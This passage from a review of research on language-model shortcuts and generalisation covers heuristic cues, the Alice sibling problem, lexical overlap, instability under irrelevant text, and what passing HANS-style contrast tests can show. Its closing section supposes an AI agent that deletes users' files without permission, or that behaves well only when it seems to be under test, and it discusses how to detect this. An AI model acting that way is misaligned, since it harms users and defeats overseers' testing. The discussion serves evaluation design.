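All ten models would have chosen correctly more often by comparing their own numerical estimates. The smallest models did barely better than chance, although their separate estimates often implied the right answer. The larger models chose better, but not always because their estimates were better. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate estimates than some much bigger models but still made worse choices.

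Lehmann and colleagues considered three surface cues: which item the question mentions first, which is more popular, and which has a name more closely associated with words like "longest". These cues are often right. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, so a model that chooses it may be using either its height or its fame. They therefore used a factorial design, selecting questions so that the three cues and the model's own numbers were each right half the time and all 16 combinations of right and wrong were equally common.

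They then measured the effect of each cue by the risk ratio:

RR = P(correct | the cue favours the right answer) / P(correct | the cue favours the wrong answer)

If a model is right 60% of the time when the longer river is the more popular one and 50% of the time when it isn't, the risk ratio for popularity is 1.2.

| Factor | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of mention | Largest cue effect in every model, almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B |
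| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with words like "longest" | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | Increases with size, to about 1.5 for the largest models |

A simple statistical model using only surface cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own numbers did. For the larger models, their own numbers were the better predictor. The 32-billion-parameter models' choices also matched their numbers more often when the two values were far apart and a rough estimate was good enough.

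Reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their choices still didn't always match their numbers. In some cases the model appeared to choose first and then produce numbers to support its choice. In others, the numbers in its reasoning differed from those it gave when asked directly. This makes it less clear that a model "knows" a value, since the value it gives may depend on the prompt.

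The study is good evidence that the tested models use these cues, because the selection separates each cue from the others. It doesn't rule out cues the researchers didn't measure, and it doesn't cover models with more than 32 billion parameters.

### The same problem with different numbers

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models by using natural variations in simple problems* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used one short problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. N and M were never above 7, and changing them changes the answer but not the structure or difficulty of the problem.

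Researchers wrote four versions of a problem with different numbers and gave each version to a model at least 30 times with each kind of prompt. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, whether the prompt asked for careful thinking, an ordinary answer or only a number. The reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on average, but their accuracy also varied widely between versions of such problems.

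To find out whether the models simply couldn't handle families or sums, the researchers kept the opening sentence and changed the question:

| Question | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Understanding the family |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Adding the two numbers |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |
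| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? (original) | M + 1 | Seeing the family from the brother's side |

The models reliably answered the three control questions for every set of numbers. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models could do the basic operations but didn't recognize that the four versions were the same problem.

The results show that the answers depended on the numbers, but not why. One possible reason is that a wrong rule can give the right answer for certain numbers. A model that always added N and M would be right whenever Alice had exactly one brother, because N + M then equals M + 1. Testing all 49 combinations of N and M from 1 to 7 would expose a rule like this.

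The study appeared in January 2026, but the models named here date from 2023 to early 2025, so it doesn't show whether later models have the same problem.

### Word overlap inside newer models

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests whether shared words influence a model's internal representations of sentences. It uses groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. A model passes if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the distances were random, a model would pass a third of the time.

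The tests covered Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without training to follow instructions, and two models built for comparing the meanings of texts. In Llama and Gemma, failures were most common around the middle layers and became rarer towards the end, but didn't disappear. Training to follow instructions helped mainly in the later layers. The two specialized models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing, but had much more trouble when only an attribute changed, such as a colour, or when two things swapped roles.

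The second kind of distractor resembles the swaps in HANS and PAWS, so systems that search for documents by comparing representations still have the problem. This is only indirect evidence about models that answer questions, because their representations may reflect word overlap even if their answers don't depend on it.

### Changed answers behind a steady average

A model's average score can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) showed this by putting 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before exam questions. These words are irrelevant to the questions, so they should not change a reliable model's answers.

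For each question *i*, they estimated how often the model was right without the extra text and how often with it, using 20 answers in each condition. The difference is Δᵢ. They then calculated the average size of the change over N questions, ignoring its direction:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + ... + |Δ_N|) / N

If one question goes from 90% to 50% correct and another from 20% to 60%, the average change is zero and the instability is 40 points. The researchers also measured the average drop in accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Instability and this drop would both be above zero by chance even if the extra text had no effect, so the researchers estimated the chance amount from the answers without extra text and subtracted it.

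The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Average change | Instability | Average loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
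| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average accuracy barely changed, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of the questions fell by about 16 points. The affected questions differed from model to model, and the mean correlation between the changes was zero. Replacing the made-up words with ordinary web pages also caused instability.

These models used no reasoning or as little as the provider allowed, and more reasoning partly reduced the effect. Answers changed somewhat more on questions where a model was already unsure. The extra text contains no cue to the answer, so the changes don't show that a model used a particular shortcut. However, comparing only average accuracy before and after an edit can miss most of the edit's effect. Contrast consistency avoids this problem because it compares answers to related items.

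### What a pass can mean

HANS has been public since 2019, so newer models may have seen its sentences, or many others from the same templates, in training. Nezhurina and colleagues found signs of possible leakage with the Alice problem. They tested models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on versions that existed before the model's release and on versions they wrote afterwards, and the results differed. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the problem, its accuracy rose from zero to a high level on all the versions.

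New test items can help to separate the possible reasons for a pass on HANS:

| Why the model passed | New items that would test this | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't use the heuristic | New words, templates and constructions | It passes all of them |
| It memorized the published sentences | The same templates with different nouns and verbs | It does worse |
| It learned the templates | The same constructions in longer, natural sentences | It passes with new words but fails here |
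| It learned which answer goes with the test's style | Sentences in the same style with the opposite correct answer | It gives the old answer |
| It uses the heuristic only on other inputs | New constructions, subjects and lengths | It fails on some of these |

The heuristic has to give the wrong answer on the new items, or a model that uses it could pass again. Researchers should also test people on the new items, to check that they aren't just harder than the old ones, and keep some of them private. The items should vary in length, since training on HANS-like examples helped BERT much less with long sentences than with short ones.

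A model can also get the right answer by a method that the test's designers didn't intend. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined how frontier models reached their answers to science problems. Depending on the model, it classified 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers scored as correct as shortcut solutions. The share rose from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions.

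Simple answer formats make this more likely. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-4o scored 23% on the full task, which required an explanation, and 51% when it only had to answer yes or no. The scores for gemini-3.1-pro-preview were 94% and 97%, so its yes-or-no score was a much better guide to its full-task performance. HANS also has only two labels, which is another reason to look at each construction separately.

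### Do contrast sets have only negative predictive power?

Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that a model has misplaced part of the boundary between labels, but a pass can't confirm that the whole boundary is right, because nobody can write and label every input near the original example. They point out that ordinary test sets and challenge sets have the same limitation.

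This is true of the claim that a model is right everywhere near the original. But a pass can still be evidence against a particular heuristic. Suppose that a heuristic gives the wrong answer on every item of a test, and that a model follows it on a share *q* of such items. If the items are independent, the chance that the model gets all *n* of them right is at most

(1 − q)ⁿ

A model that used the heuristic half the time would get ten items right in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts. If a model makes no errors on 300 items, we can be 95% confident that *q*, the rate at which it uses the heuristic, is below 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. For a large number of items *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

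The result applies only to the kind of item the researchers sampled. GPT-4's score of 100% on the non-entailed overlap pairs is strong evidence that it didn't accept every hypothesis made from the premise's words. But it wrongly accepted about a quarter of the subsequence pairs, whose hypotheses also consist of words from the premise. So it could sometimes have used the narrower subsequence heuristic, although people find many of these sentences difficult too.

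A large number of items can also make a test look broader than it is. The non-entailed overlap pairs come from only five templates. With thousands of sentences, we can measure a model's performance on those five well, but we have only five observations from which to judge how it handles other constructions. Even if the five were a random sample of all constructions, passing them all would only show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than 45% of constructions. McCoy and colleagues chose the five by hand, so even this limit isn't guaranteed.

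### Safety in untested conditions

The same reasoning applies to the claim that an AI system will behave safely in conditions nobody has tested. Suppose a company wants to show that its AI agent never deletes a user's files without permission. It runs thousands of tests and the agent deletes nothing. An agent that never deletes files would produce these results, but so would one that deletes them only during very long tasks, or only when nothing in its input suggests a test, if the tests included neither condition. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish these agents, so behavioural tests alone can't establish that the tendency to delete files is absent.

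The best reply is to make a narrower claim. If the company draws 3,000 tasks at random from those its customers give the agent, and the agent makes no unauthorized deletions, the company can be 95% confident that they happen in fewer than 0.1% of such tasks. It can then restrict the agent to tasks of this kind, watch for unusual ones, and repeat the tests whenever the agent or its uses change. This supports a claim about what the agent will do within a stated range of tasks, though it doesn't prove that the tendency is absent.

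Even this claim may be too weak, because with a million tasks a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still allow almost 1,000 deletions a day. The claim also assumes that future tasks resemble the sample, which won't be true if someone is looking for a request that makes the agent delete files.

Contrasts can help test a specific worry, such as that an agent behaves well only when it seems to be in a test. Researchers can give the agent the same task and the same chance to delete files, but change the details that suggest a test. If an agent with this problem would certainly delete files once those details were gone, and the tested agent doesn't, that is evidence against the worry, but only for the details they changed. Researchers should also vary conditions that seem irrelevant. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's made-up words changed some models' answers to exam questions, so a test with short prompts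 may not show how an agent will respond to the same request after hours of other work.
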